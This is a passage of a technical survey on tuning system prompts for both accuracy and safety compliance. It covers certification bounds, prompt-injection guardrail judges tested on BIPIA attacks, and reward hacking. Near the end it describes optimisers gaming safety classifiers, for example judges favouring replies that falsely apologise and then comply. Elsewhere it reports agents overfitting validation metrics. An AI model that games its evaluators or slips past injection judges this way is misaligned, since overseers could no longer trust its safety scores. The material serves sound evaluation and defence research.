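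Security is measured on 150 items and is a little more certain, but thresholds are sensitive to small errors. The rank 2 prompt had 135 safe replies out of 150, exactly 0.900. One more unsafe reply would have put it below the limit and moved the choice to the rank 1 prompt. Its true compliance could easily be 0.87 or 0.93. Certifying that the true rate is above a limit takes a separate statistical procedure.

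Another reason to treat the top scores cautiously is that Sinha and colleagues seem to have ranked prompts on the test set, which makes the winners look somewhat better than they would on new examples. On all six tasks, the order of the top five prompts matches their weighted scores on the test items.

### Whether accuracy has to fall

On sentiment analysis, SoS gained security with almost no loss of accuracy. Its best prompt scored 0.93 on accuracy and 1.00 on security. Three of its four rivals also scored 0.93 on accuracy, and the fourth, PhaseEvo, scored 0.94 but only 0.63 on security. In the conference version, Sinha and colleagues give two prompts that both scored 0.93 on accuracy. One just asks for the sentiment of some statements and scored 0.27 on security. The other adds instructions to help only with legal and ethical tasks and output only sentiment labels, and it scored 0.98 on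 security.

The task makes that result less surprising. If a prompt allows only "positive", "negative" or "neutral" as an answer, a model that follows it can't help with a harmful question. The sentence restricting the output may well improve both security and accuracy. On the same task, Llama 3 8B got 0.94 on accuracy and 1.00 on security, and Mistral 7B got 0.79 and 0.993, so security was easy even for a model that was worse at the task. The bank's assistant can't use this restriction because it writes free text.

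On orthography, the most secure prompt scored 0.933 on security, against 0.407 for PhaseEvo's prompt, but was 11 points less accurate. The security gap is much too large to be chance. The accuracy gap is only about 1.2 standard errors if the test had 50 items, or 1.7 if it had 100, so a tradeoff between security and accuracy is plausible but not established.

The front slopes downwards even when accuracy and compliance don't conflict, because any prompt that another prompt beats on both scores is removed. If a developer measured 20 equally good prompts with some noise, the front would still look like a trade-off. To show a real conflict, the developer has to remeasure a few prompts from the front on new examples.

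Aboah Boateng, Johnson and colleagues (2026) also found in *SAPO* that the goals need not conflict. Their system uses separate agents to write prompts, attack them, measure accuracy and criticise the results. It favours prompts that exceed a minimum security score and shifts the weights between objectives during the search. On six tasks, with the attack benchmark HarmBench as the security test, it reached perfect security and the highest combined accuracy, at least 2.6% above optimisers that tuned for a single objective. However, the tasks come from Instruction Induction and BIG-Bench Hard, which SoS also used. They are mostly short exercises with one right answer, and a model can solve them without handling a harmful request.

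Both studies kept the accuracy examples separate from the harmful questions, so a prompt could lose accuracy only because its safety wording interfered with the task, for example by making the prompt longer. In the bank's case, the objectives can conflict in two more ways.

One conflict between accuracy and compliance comes only from how tickets are scored. If correct refusals count as unresolved tickets, every gain in compliance lowers accuracy by definition. The bank can remove this conflict by grading requests for advice on compliance only.

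The other comes from false refusals, which rose from 4% to 6.7% with the more cautious prompt in the earlier example. If only one ticket in 20 is an allowed question that sounds like a request for advice, the extra false refusals would lower overall accuracy by about 0.14 points. No test on a few hundred tickets would detect that drop, even though customers comparing savings accounts would be turned away about two-thirds more often. The bank needs to include those questions as a separate group in the search set, with enough weight to affect which prompt the search selects.

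### Limits that the optimiser ignores

Many developers who want a threshold write it as a penalty, because most optimisers accept only a single score:

score = A(π) − λ · max(0, τ − S(π)).

Here λ sets the accuracy penalty for each unit by which compliance falls short. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves programs by having a language model rewrite them, can use similar penalties. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns that the optimiser may score higher by ignoring the constraint than by obeying it. Google recommends raising the penalty weight substantially and, if the behaviour continues, adding an instruction to the problem description that any solution violating the constraint is invalid regardless of its score.

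The orthography prompts show how this happens. With τ = 0.9 and λ = 0.3, the rank 2 prompt meets the limit and keeps its score of 0.64. The rank 4 prompt falls 0.1 short and loses 0.03, but it still wins with a score of 0.66, even though its security is 0.80 and the developer asked for 0.90. The penalty works only when λ exceeds about 0.55, and the developer could not have known this beforehand because that value depends on prompts the search had not yet written.

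Google's second remedy should carry over to prompt tuning, where a language model also writes the candidates and can be given instructions. The written safety guidance in Mukherjee and Tanjim's search had a similar purpose. But an instruction does not change the score, so if the model writes a violating prompt anyway, that prompt can still score highest.

Google's documentation describes a firmer version, in which the evaluator returns a large negative value whenever a candidate falls below the limit. This acts as a true threshold, but if every early prompt falls below it, they all get the same very low score, and the optimiser gets no information about which came closest.

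AWS recommends a similar method, a "hard-fail gate", whenever at least one requirement is non-negotiable. A reply that fails the safety check scores zero, whatever its quality. AWS argues that with weights alone, the optimiser can raise the score by trading safety for quality, and that a gate prevents this.

That is true of a single reply but not of a prompt, because the service scores each example separately and then combines the scores. If it averages them, a violation can remove at most one example's credit. Suppose three of the bank's 300 search tickets ask for investment advice. A prompt that breaks the ban on all three lowers its average by at most one point out of 100, and it can make up the difference by resolving a few more card disputes. The gate therefore acts as a weight whose size depends on how many advice tickets are in the search set. To make the ban binding, the bank has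 to compute the share of advice tickets on which the prompt complies and compare it with the limit. If the tool allows only a score per example, the bank can at least add advice tickets until breaking the ban lowers the average substantially.

### Finding the best prompt above a threshold on a small budget

Scoring every candidate prompt on hundreds of examples takes a lot of compute, and most candidates don't merit it. *Efficient Multi-Objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-Exploration Bandits* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents GENSEC, a method for allocating a fixed number of evaluations across a fixed list of prompts to find the most accurate one above a threshold. GENSEC does not write new prompts, but it could screen candidates during a search or choose among them at the end.

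The mathematics comes from bandit problems, in which a gambler has several slot machines with unknown payouts and must find the best one with a limited number of pulls. Here each prompt is a machine, and a pull is one run on a random example, which returns a score for each objective. GENSEC works in rounds:

1. It shares the round's evaluations among the prompts still in the running.
2. It estimates both scores for each prompt.
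3. It ranks all the prompts that appear to meet the threshold by accuracy, and places below them all those that appear to miss it, ranked by compliance.
4. It keeps a fixed number from the top of the list and drops the rest.

The ranking rule solves the problem of the large negative value. When no prompt meets the limit, the ones closest to it survive.

If a search starts with 100 prompts, halves the list every round and has 1,000 evaluations in total, each prompt gets one or two evaluations in the first round, and the last two prompts get about 70 each in the final one. Having so few evaluations makes the early rounds risky for a compliance objective, where each reply either passes or fails. A prompt that complies 95% of the time can fail its only evaluation, fall below any threshold and drop out. To reduce this risk, one version of GENSEC trains a small neural network to predict scores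 from an embedding, a numerical summary of the prompt's text, so that results for one prompt also inform the estimates for similar ones.

Li and colleagues prove, for a simplified version with linear predictions, that the chance of missing the best prompt falls exponentially as the budget grows. The rate depends on a gap that is at most the distance between the best prompt's compliance and the threshold. In the orthography example, the rank 2 prompt's compliance is exactly equal to the threshold of 0.9, so the gap is zero and the bound gives no guarantee. The search is much more reliable with a threshold that the best prompt clears comfortably, but a developer rarely knows in advance what threshold that would be.

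Li and colleagues tested GENSEC on summarising news articles, with no safety objective. They scored prompts mainly by overlap with a reference summary, subject to a constraint on brevity. For each dataset, they had Llama 3 generate 200 prompts, narrowed these to 100, and allowed an average of three to ten evaluations per prompt. With a large enough budget, GENSEC recovered more than 80% of the best qualifying prompt's score in one setting and more than 90% in another. Spreading the evaluations evenly across prompts recovered 20% to 50%.

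These figures count a prompt as qualifying if it reaches 90% of the threshold. That allowance is reasonable when the constraint is brevity, but for a bank that requires 95% compliance, it would admit a prompt with 85.5%, which breaks the rule nearly three times as often as the limit allows. Brevity is also easy to measure from a single output, whereas ten evaluations will usually miss a violation that happens in one reply out of 20. GENSEC's approach is promising for compliance, but its published results don't show how well it would work for that purpose.

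### Searching for the whole front

A developer who keeps the whole front needs a search that explores all of it. *MAGE* found that three candidates per round had accuracies too similar for the front to guide the search usefully, while with five the front became informative.

Zhao, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Prompt Optimization*, trained a model to write prompts without combining the objectives into one number. Their method, ParetoPrompt, has the model write two prompts for the same input and compares the resulting outputs. If one output is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, training makes the model more likely to write the prompt that produced it. If neither output beats the other, training only discourages the model from strongly preferring one prompt, which keeps it exploring different parts of the Pareto front. Zhao and colleagues report results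 that match or beat those of methods that add, multiply or otherwise combine the scores.

ParetoPrompt uses only comparisons, so stretching or rescaling a classifier's scores doesn't affect it as long as their order stays the same. If the classifier ranks two outputs in the wrong order, though, the comparison would be wrong.

Comparisons also become uninformative as objectives are added, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. If the objectives are independent and ties are rare, one of two random outputs beats the other on every objective half the time when there are two objectives, but only one time in eight when there are four. Google Cloud similarly recommends using no more than three to five metrics with AlphaEvolve, because with too many, almost every program is the best at something. A bank with a dozen rules would do better to group them into one or two compliance scores than to treat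 each rule as a separate objective.

### What common tuning tools accept

Most of the common tools can take compliance into account, but few do so without extra work. According to Google Cloud's *Data-driven prompt optimizer*, the tool of that name has a built-in safety metric for whether a response contains unsafe text. Developers can combine it with other metrics by giving each a weight, and the tool uses a weighted sum by default. Of these tools, it supports a weighted safety metric most directly.

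Investment advice is not unsafe text in the general sense, so the bank would need a custom metric to measure compliance with its ban. The tool accepts only one custom metric at a time, so the bank would have to measure ticket resolution with a standard metric or write one function that computes both scores. Google recommends 50 to 100 sample prompts. A random sample of 100 tickets would contain about one request for advice, so the bank would have to add more of them deliberately.

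The Bedrock optimiser takes one metric per run, so developers have to build any weights, gates or penalties into it. They can do this with a custom program or a language-model judge that grades several dimensions and gives an overall score. AWS warns that a judge without fixed weights may weight the dimensions differently from call to call, and advises developers to fix the weights in the criteria or in code. DSPy's version of GEPA also requires developers to do any combining in their own metric.

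Comet's *Define metrics*, part of the documentation for its open-source Opik optimiser, describes a multi-metric objective that takes a list of metrics and a list of weights. For safety, Comet suggests adding its moderation metric, or a custom LLM judge, to "gate" unsafe answers. But a weighted combination doesn't reliably block unsafe answers, because high enough accuracy can make up for them. Developers should also check whether a higher score on the safety metric means a safer answer. Opik uses negative weights for raw quantities that should be low, such as cost, so a classifier that returns the probability of harm would also need a negative weight.

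The GEPA library's per-objective front leaves out balanced prompts, so GEPA's documentation includes sample code for a replacement that draws parents evenly from all prompts on the true front. The documentation recommends this replacement when there are only a few objectives. The replacement changes only how parents are chosen, so the bank would still have to search the stored candidates and apply its threshold or weights itself.

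## Fixing a limit on violations and certifying it

A prompt that reached 96% compliance during the search may fall short of a 95% threshold in use. The optimiser picked it for its high score, which is partly luck, an effect known as the winner's curse. Suppose 16 prompts each break the bank's ban on giving advice in 10% of advice requests, and the bank tests each prompt on 100 such requests. Each measured violation rate has a standard error of 3 points, and the lowest of the 16 falls about 1.77 standard errors below the true rate on average. The selected prompt would therefore have a measured violation rate of only about 5%.

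*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in ordinary prompt tuning by comparing GEPA's validation scores with accuracy on 600 held-out examples. With 16 validation examples, GEPA appeared to gain 38.8 points on TREC, a benchmark for classifying questions, but gained only 19.2 on the held-out examples. On Banking77, which sorts bank customers' messages by topic, the apparent gain was 18.8 points and the held-out gain was 1.2, so the real gain could be zero. With 256 validation examples, the apparent and held-out gains differed by at most 3 points. GEPA's held-out gain was about the same with either validation set, so the smaller set inflated its scores without leading to worse prompts. MIPROv2, however, found better prompts on TREC with the larger set.

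The obvious remedy is to measure the final prompt on a held-out set. In Hu and Tang's tuning loops, scoring the starting and final prompts on 64 held-out examples removed the bias on average, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. That may be good enough for accuracy, but for a ban the bank needs a number that the true violation rate is unlikely to exceed.

### Upper bounds and the number of test requests

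Call it a miss when a system lets through something it should stop, whether an assistant gives forbidden advice or a filter passes an attack. The Clopper–Pearson bound, published in 1934, starts from k misses in m test requests. It finds the highest true miss rate u that would still produce so few misses with probability β:

Σ C(m, j) · uʲ · (1 − u)ᵐ⁻ʲ = β, summed over j = 0, 1, …, k,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j requests out of m. The bound falls below the true rate in at most a share β of possible test sets, so β = 0.1 gives 90% confidence. The test requests must be independent draws from the same source as future ones, but the method assumes nothing else about them.

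With no misses, the equation becomes (1 − u)ᵐ = β. To show with 90% confidence that the miss rate is at most 10%, the bank needs 0.9ᵐ ≤ 0.1, which takes 22 requests (0.9²² ≈ 0.098). If the prompt misses one request, the bank needs 38 requests, and if it misses two, 52.

Many test sets used in practice are much smaller. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system for tuning agents in which one held-out set had 19 cases and the others had four to eight. Eight cases without a miss show only that the miss rate is below about 25%, and four show that it is below about 44%.

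Twenty-two requests is also the minimum. A prompt with a true miss rate of 5% has only a 32% chance of handling 22 requests without a miss, so a test this small would usually reject a prompt that is well within the limit.

The bank needs more requests if it tests several prompts and keeps one that passes. Suppose 20 prompts each break the ban 15% of the time. Each has a 2.8% chance of handling 22 requests without a violation, so if their results are independent, there is a 43% chance that at least one does. The usual fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error β by the number of prompts. With 20 prompts, β falls from 0.1 to 0.005, and the bank needs 51 requests (0.9⁵¹ ≈ 0.0046) with no violations by the prompt it certifies. It can test all 20 prompts on the same 51 requests, and the other 19 can have any number of violations.

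### Why reusing the test set spoils it

The correction works only if the bank wrote all 20 prompts before looking at any test results. As Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, once earlier results influence what an analyst tries next, the later candidates depend on the test data and the usual bounds no longer apply to them. In prompt tuning, a reflection model that reads the failures on the 51 requests can write a rule for each failure, and the next prompt will then pass all 51 without being much better on new requests. Scores also leak information, because a search that keeps whatever scores higher moves towards wording that suits those particular requests.

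Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, separate this dependence from the errors caused by picking the best of several candidates and by testing many times. Dividing the permitted error by the number of tests corrects for those errors but not for the dependence. Their solution, REUSE, returns only a pass or fail to the search for each candidate. The search can then depend on the test set only through its record of passes and failures, and a developer can count the possible records.

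Suppose the bank tries one prompt per round for 20 rounds and the optimiser learns only "pass" or "fail" each time. Each possible sequence of results leads to one next prompt, so the search could have tested any of 2²⁰ − 1, or about a million, prompts. Correcting for all of them takes 154 requests without a miss. That is only three times the number needed for 20 fixed prompts, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Each pass-or-fail result adds about 6.6 requests. If the optimiser instead saw an exact score with 150 possible values, each round would add about 48.

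| Limit on the miss rate | One prompt | 20 prompts written in advance | 20 rounds with pass-or-fail answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 51 | 154 |
| 5% | 45 | 104 | 316 |
| 1% | 230 | 528 | 1,609 |

The numbers are the fewest test requests that can certify a prompt with 90% confidence if it misses none.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE by having a language model improve a program that predicts forest types. Over 30 runs with 2,000 evaluation examples, the common rule of keeping the best of eight candidates accepted 75 changes that did not help on held-out data. REUSE accepted none, and its final programs were about as good as that rule's. A standard Bonferroni correction also accepted none, so the experiment does not show that adaptive dependence itself caused any harm. But Bonferroni gained only 2.35 points, compared with 7.02 for REUSE, probably because it spread the permitted error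 evenly over 1,600 comparisons, while REUSE allows more of it early on.

Reusing a validation set may do less harm in practice than the theory allows. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents develop machine-learning models on eight datasets. Agents that learned only whether each attempt beat the previous best did as well as agents that saw full scores. But the validation sets held at least 5,000 examples. When the agents could read the validation data and were told to maximise the validation metric at all costs, that metric was more than 10% better than the held-out one at 38 of 102 checkpoints. A prompt search on a few hundred tickets, with a reflection model that reads the failures, is probably closer to the setup where agents could read the validation data.

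### Prompt Risk Control

*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill et al., 2023) applies such bounds to a fixed list of prompts. The developer sets a risk limit α and a permitted error probability δ. The method computes an upper bound on the risk of each prompt and returns the prompts whose bound is below α. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the returned prompts meet the limit, so the developer can choose the most useful of them.

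In a chatbot experiment, Zollo and colleagues compared 20 system prompts on 3,500 user messages. The Detoxify classifier scored the toxicity of each reply, and another model scored its helpfulness. The requirement was that, with 95% confidence, at least 92.5% of replies have a toxicity of no more than 0.05. The prompt with the best average helpfulness broke this limit on held-out messages, while the prompt that Prompt Risk Control selected met it. The method can only choose from prompts that somebody has already written.

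### Certifying the prompt of a judge

Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, combine certification with automatic prompt writing. The prompt they tune belongs to the guardrail, an LLM judge that reads a text and answers BLOCK or ALLOW. They look for the prompt p that solves

maximise U(p) subject to R(p) ≤ α,

where U is the share of benign inputs that the judge passes and R is the share of attacks that it misses. In the earlier terms, 1 − U is the judge's false-alarm rate and 1 − R its hit rate.

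If a classifier returns a graded score, a developer can meet the limit by moving the threshold. Many hosted language models return only a verdict, so the developer has to change the prompt instead, and its wording can matter a lot. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested four prompts for Llama 3.1 8B as a judge of attacks hidden in documents. The judge caught 11.0% of attacks with the plainest prompt and 93.0% with one that told it to act as a security analyst, while false alarms rose from 1.4% to 18.9%. These rates imply that d′ rose from about 1.0 to 2.4, so the judge got better at telling attacks from harmless documents and did not just shift its threshold. But the analyst prompt also flagged 91.1% of one set of harmless emails, which makes it unusable for screening mail.

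Jawad and colleagues split their labelled data three ways. They write prompts using the training part, certify them on the certification part and report results on the test part. CPS, short for certified prompt search, keeps writing and certifying apart:

1. It draws 20 random samples from the training data, each a fifth of its size, and runs GEPA on each, which gives 20 candidate prompts.
2. It runs the judge with every prompt on the certification attacks and computes a Clopper–Pearson bound for each at β = 0.1/20 = 0.005.
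3. It keeps the prompts whose bound is at or below α.
4. Among those, it returns the prompt that passes the most benign certification inputs. If no prompt qualifies, it returns nothing.

The fourth step needs no further correction for missed attacks, because the bounds hold for all 20 prompts at once.

The weakness of CPS is that GEPA never learns what the limit is. If none of the 20 prompts misses few enough attacks, certification cannot create one that does. CRISP, the second method, feeds the certificates back into the search. It starts from one prompt and runs 20 rounds, each with up to two rewrites:

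1. It takes the certified prompt that passes the most benign training inputs and asks a language model to make it less strict, showing it up to three benign inputs that the prompt wrongly blocked.
2. It takes the uncertified prompt that misses the fewest training attacks and asks for a stricter version, showing it up to three attacks that got through.
3. It computes an upper bound on each new prompt's miss rate through a procedure that gives the search very little information about the certification attacks.
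4. When the rounds end, it returns the certified prompt that passes the most benign certification inputs, which the search has not touched until then.

The procedure in the third step, Guess-and-Check, comes from *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019). It first computes an upper bound from the training attacks. If that bound exceeds α, the prompt fails and the procedure doesn't use the certification attacks. Otherwise, it computes the same bound from the certification attacks. If the training bound is higher, the procedure releases the training bound, so the only new information the search gets is that the check succeeded. If not, it releases a rounded version of the certification result plus a safety margin, and counts a failure.

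Every check reduces the error permitted for the next one, and failures reduce it further. If the total permitted error is 0.1, the first check gets 0.037 and the tenth gets 0.00037 if no earlier check has failed. At α = 0.1, a prompt that misses no training attacks needs 32 of them to pass the first stage at the first check and 76 at the tenth. Deepset, the smallest attack dataset, has 58 training attacks, so at most four prompts can reach its certification attacks at that limit. The search stops once the procedure can no longer give a valid answer.

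Jawad and colleagues count the possible records of checks, much as in the pass-or-fail example, to prove that CRISP's certificates hold with 90% confidence. Under a second guarantee, the returned prompt passes almost as many benign inputs as the best certified one, but this guarantee is loose. CRISP can produce up to 41 prompts in 20 rounds, counting the starting one. With that many prompts and the 897 benign certification inputs of the largest attack dataset, the returned prompt's pass rate could be about 12 percentage points below the best one's, and the guarantee has a further 10% chance of error.

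### What the certified prompts achieved

BIPIA, the larger attack dataset, contains documents and emails, some of which hide an instruction meant to hijack the model that reads them. Jawad and colleagues used 600 examples to write prompts, 1,800 for certification (903 of them attacks) and 597 for the final test. The table gives the test results for two judges.

| Method | gpt-4o-mini: attacks missed | gpt-4o-mini: benign passed | gpt-5.4-mini: attacks missed | gpt-5.4-mini: benign passed |
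|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned prompt | 60% | 90% | 38% | 93% |
| GEPA | 33% | 90% | 40% | 95% |
| MIPROv2 | 37% | 88% | 21% | 88% |
| ProTeGi | 19% | 80% | 15% | 78% |
| CPS, α = 0.1 | 6% | 84% | none certified | none certified |
| CRISP, α = 0.1 | 2% | 58% | 1% | 78% |
| CPS, α = 0.2 | 12% | 86% | none certified | none certified |
| CRISP, α = 0.2 | 11% | 86% | 14% | 85% |
| CPS, α = 0.3 | 25% | 88% | 17% | 86% |
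| CRISP, α = 0.3 | 20% | 86% | 18% | 89% |

With gpt-5.4-mini as the judge, GEPA, which tunes for average accuracy, missed 40% of attacks, against 38% for the untuned prompt. That difference is well within chance on 294 test attacks. CRISP at α = 0.2 missed 14% of attacks and passed 85% of benign inputs. ProTeGi, the ordinary optimiser that came closest to CRISP, missed 15% and passed 78%.

The comparison favours the certified methods in two ways. They used the 1,800 certification examples in addition to the 600 training examples that the other optimisers had, and they were designed to limit missed attacks, while the others were designed to maximise average accuracy. GEPA with a penalty for missed attacks might have come much closer to their results.

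Across two judges, two attack datasets and three limits, CPS found no certifiable prompt in 4 of 12 settings, while CRISP found one in all 12. Part of the reason is sample size. Each GEPA run inside CPS had only 120 examples on BIPIA and about 26 on Deepset, a quarter of them set aside for validation. The certification sets also differ in size. To be certified at a 10% limit, a prompt can miss at most five of Deepset's 149 attacks (3.4%), compared with about 67 of BIPIA's 903 (7.4%). The search itself also contributed. CPS failed on BIPIA with gpt-5.4-mini at α = 0.2 even though the certification set was large, so GEPA had apparently not written a strict enough prompt.

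Relaxing the limit lets more benign inputs through. With gpt-4o-mini on BIPIA, CRISP passed 58% of them at α = 0.1 and 86% at α = 0.3. Most of that gap probably comes from a poor run at α = 0.1, since CPS passed 84% at the same limit. Each entry in the table comes from one search, and a repeat of CRISP with gpt-5.4-mini at α = 0.2 passed 83% instead of 85%. In that repeat, the starting prompt failed certification, a single rewrite passed, and the selected prompt no longer changed after ten rounds.

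All the certified prompts met their limits on the test data, usually by a wide margin. Jawad and colleagues also ran CRISP on 50 random re-splits of BIPIA with gpt-4o-mini. At α = 0.2, it certified a prompt in 49 of them, and all 49 stayed under the limit, with an average miss rate of 9%. At α = 0.3, it certified a prompt in all 50, and all stayed under the limit, with an average of 15%. The re-splits draw on the same pool, so they are not 50 independent tests, but the method looks conservative. Its average miss rate was about half the limit, which may mean that it blocks some benign traffic unnecessarily.

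Dedicated classifiers gave very mixed results.

| Classifier | BIPIA: attacks missed | BIPIA: benign passed | Deepset: attacks missed | Deepset: benign passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 15% | 86% | 8% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard | 13% | 78% | 7% | 14% |
| ProtectAI | 88% | 88% | 55% | 99% |
| Model Armor | 94% | 98% | 72% | 98% |

Without any tuning, PIGuard did about as well on BIPIA as the best certified judge prompts at α = 0.2. A developer could certify it too, since missing 15% of 294 attacks gives a Clopper–Pearson bound of about 18%, below a 20% limit. The tuned judge is easier to adapt to a new policy, such as the bank's ban, because a developer can rewrite the prompt, while a classifier trained on attacks would need new training data.

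The method also works on outputs, but it did not beat ordinary tuning there. Jawad and colleagues had the judge screen assistant replies for leaked system prompts and for private information, both with α = 0.3. On private information, MIPROv2 missed 13% of violations and passed 97% of benign replies, CPS missed 15% and passed 97%, and CRISP missed 22% and passed 96%. With the certificate, the developer knew in advance that the limit would probably hold, but the certificate did not improve the judge.

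### Inputs that differ from the test data

A certificate applies only to inputs drawn from the same source as the certification data. It no longer holds if attackers change their methods, customers start asking different questions or the provider updates the judge model. Such changes can have a large effect on the miss rate. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), an LLM judge with a fixed threshold missed 31.2% of direct attacks and 80.5% of a type of indirect attack. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) reports that both versions of Prompt Guard it tested missed more than 90% of attacks in a mixture made up mostly of BIPIA attacks, whereas Jawad and colleagues measured a miss rate of 13% on their own version of BIPIA. The two tests differ in ways that make a direct comparison unsafe, but they suggest that how researchers build test inputs from one benchmark can greatly change the miss rate.

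Zollo and colleagues offer a partial remedy when the developer has unlabelled examples of the new inputs. Their method gives more weight to the old examples that resemble the new ones and widens the bound to cover the uncertainty in those weights. They tested it by certifying a prompt's median toxicity on deliberately harmful requests, using scores from ordinary chat. The unadjusted bound failed because it was 0.00078 and the actual median was 0.00083. The adjusted bound, 0.01541, held, but it was almost 19 times the actual median. The bank could not use this method against an attack that nobody has seen.

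The guarantee also doesn't cover attackers who adapt, because they can try again after a failure. If a judge missed 10% of attempts independently, at least one of ten attempts would get through 65% of the time. Jawad and colleagues tried up to 100 altered versions of each of 30 BIPIA attacks against gpt-4o-mini, counting an attack as successful if any version got through. The success rate reached 80% by 40 versions against MIPROv2's prompt and by 100 versions against GEPA's. Against CRISP's prompt for α = 0.1, it stayed at or below 7% (two of the 30 attacks). That is encouraging, but if this is the prompt from the main experiment, it also blocked 42% of benign inputs, and a judge that blocks so much is hard to get past.

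### Certifying the assistant instead of the judge

Jawad and colleagues could count missed attacks directly because every input came with a label. To tune its assistant's prompt, the bank would need labels for the replies, which change with every new prompt. If its compliance classifier supplied those labels, the certificate would bound the share of replies that the classifier flags, not the share that break the ban. Jawad and colleagues did not test this case, but the limitation follows from how the bound works. The chatbot result of Zollo and colleagues has the same limitation because it bounds Detoxify's scores.

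In the earlier invented example, prompt B gives forbidden advice 10% of the time, but the classifier flags only 6.8% of its replies. If the classifier flags 68 of 1,000 replies, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is about 7.9%. The bank could then certify prompt B below 8% with 90% confidence, even though its true violation rate is 10%. Testing more requests would not fix this, because it would only estimate the classifier's flag rate more precisely.

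Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe a correction for this in *Noisy but Valid*. People label a small set of replies to estimate the classifier's sensitivity s and specificity t. Replacing v with α in the earlier formula for the measured violation rate turns the limit on true violations into a limit on the flagged share, which the method lowers further to allow for errors in the estimates. For prompt B and α = 0.08, with s = 0.5 and t = 0.98, the flagged share would have to be below 5.8%, so its 6.8% fails. As before, the human labels should come from replies written with the prompt under test. Feng and colleagues also show that if the classifier is too poor, the human labels alone give a stronger test than combining them with the large classifier-labelled set.

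The bank can certify a single finalist without the classifier. It can choose the prompt with any optimiser and classifier, then have people read the replies to 52 new advice requests. If no more than two replies break the ban, the bank can be 90% confident that the true violation rate for such requests is at most 10%. Certifying a 1% limit at the same confidence would take at least 230 replies with no violations.

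## Why an optimiser exploits the classifier's errors

People can check one finalist by reading its replies, but during the search the classifier grades every candidate. The optimiser keeps the prompts with the best grades, so it can collect wording that the classifier gets wrong in the prompt's favour. The argument that this will happen has four premises:

1. The classifier gives some replies a better score than they deserve.
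2. Rewording the prompt can make the assistant produce more of those replies.
3. The search keeps whichever prompt scores higher.
4. At some point in the search, producing more misjudged replies is an easier way to raise the score than following the rules better.

If all four premises hold, the compliance score can rise while the assistant's behaviour stays the same or gets worse. This can happen even if the language model that writes the prompts has no information about the classifier's weakness, because the search keeps the prompts that score higher. The premise that a search keeps higher-scoring prompts just describes how a search works, but each of the other three can fail.

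### True reward, proxy reward and the proxy gap

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) formalises this argument. It compares three ways to raise a language model's score: changing its weights, picking the best of several replies, and rewriting its prompt. The paper contains mathematics, a worked example with invented numbers and a reading of published results, but no new experiments on language models.

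The true reward R(x, y) is the quality of reply y to request x that the developer cares about. The proxy reward R̂(x, y) is the score that the evaluator gives. For a prompt π, J(π) and Ĵ(π) are the averages of the two over requests and replies, and the proxy gap is the difference:

g(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π).

For the bank, R is 1 if a reply respects the ban on investment advice and 0 if it doesn't, and R̂ is 1 if the classifier passes the reply and 0 if it doesn't. In the earlier invented example, prompt A respected the ban in 94% of replies and the classifier passed 92.7%, a gap of −1.3 points. Prompt B respected it in 90% of replies and the classifier passed 93.2%, a gap of +3.2 points. Moving from A to B raises the proxy by half a point and lowers the true reward by four points.

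Wahi treats a rising proxy with a falling true reward as the characteristic sign of over-optimisation. However, a search can also exploit an error without changing the true reward. A gap doesn't prove that a search exploited anything, since the classifier may have overrated the starting prompt too. Wahi therefore suggests also reporting the change in the gap, g(π) − g(π₀), where π₀ is the starting prompt. From A to B, the change is 4.5 points. The bank can calculate this only if people read replies to estimate J, and they make mistakes too.

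The framework builds on the Proxy Compression Hypothesis from *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). Under this hypothesis, reward hacking, which means raising a score by exploiting its flaws, inevitably results from compressing a rich goal into a limited signal, optimising hard against that signal, and letting the model and the evaluator adapt to each other. Wahi's version is weaker and, I think, easier to defend. A single number can rank outputs perfectly well for a particular task, so compression alone doesn't show that hacking will follow.

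### Which errors a search can use

An optimiser cannot exploit every error. If an evaluator adds the same constant to every score, so that R̂ = R + c, the best prompt still ranks first, as Wahi points out. But the constant matters when the developer sets a fixed threshold. With c = 0.03, a prompt that complies 93% of the time would score 96% and pass a 95% threshold.

A classifier can also make many mistakes at the same rate for every prompt. In terms of the true violation rate v and the classifier's sensitivity s and specificity t, the measured compliance is

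t − v(s + t − 1).

As long as s + t is greater than 1, fewer violations always mean a higher score, so the ranking on compliance is right. But the classifier's errors shrink the differences in score. With s = 0.5 and t = 0.98, cutting violations by ten points raises the score by only 4.8, so in a weighted sum compliance counts about half as much as the developer intended. The bank can correct this by increasing the weight on compliance.

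Random classifier errors have no pattern for an optimiser to exploit, but they also give it no guidance towards better prompts. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) describes an optimiser in which one language model compares the outputs of two prompts and another rewrites the losing prompt. Without an answer key, the comparing model picked the better prompt on a task about ambiguous pronouns only 42% to 54% of the time, even with ties counted as correct, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points. With 50 labelled examples, the comparing model was right 90% of the time and the average rewrite raised accuracy by about 11 points.

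A search can use the errors that depend on how a reply is written. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) measured several of these in *Safer or Luckier?*, which tested 11 language models as safety judges. They took replies to 576 safety-related prompts, made a copy of each with one superficial change, and asked the judge which of the two was safer. The right answer was always a tie. One change made the reply open with an apology and a statement that the chatbot could not respond, even though it then responded in full.

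The apologising copy had a net win rate of 97% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and 66% with Llama 3 70B, where 0% means no preference. Command R preferred the copy without the apology (−49%), and Command R Plus was nearly neutral. A closing offer of further help made little difference to most judges, and a fake citation tended to count against a reply. Which phrase works therefore depends on the judge, so a developer can't safely guess it in advance.

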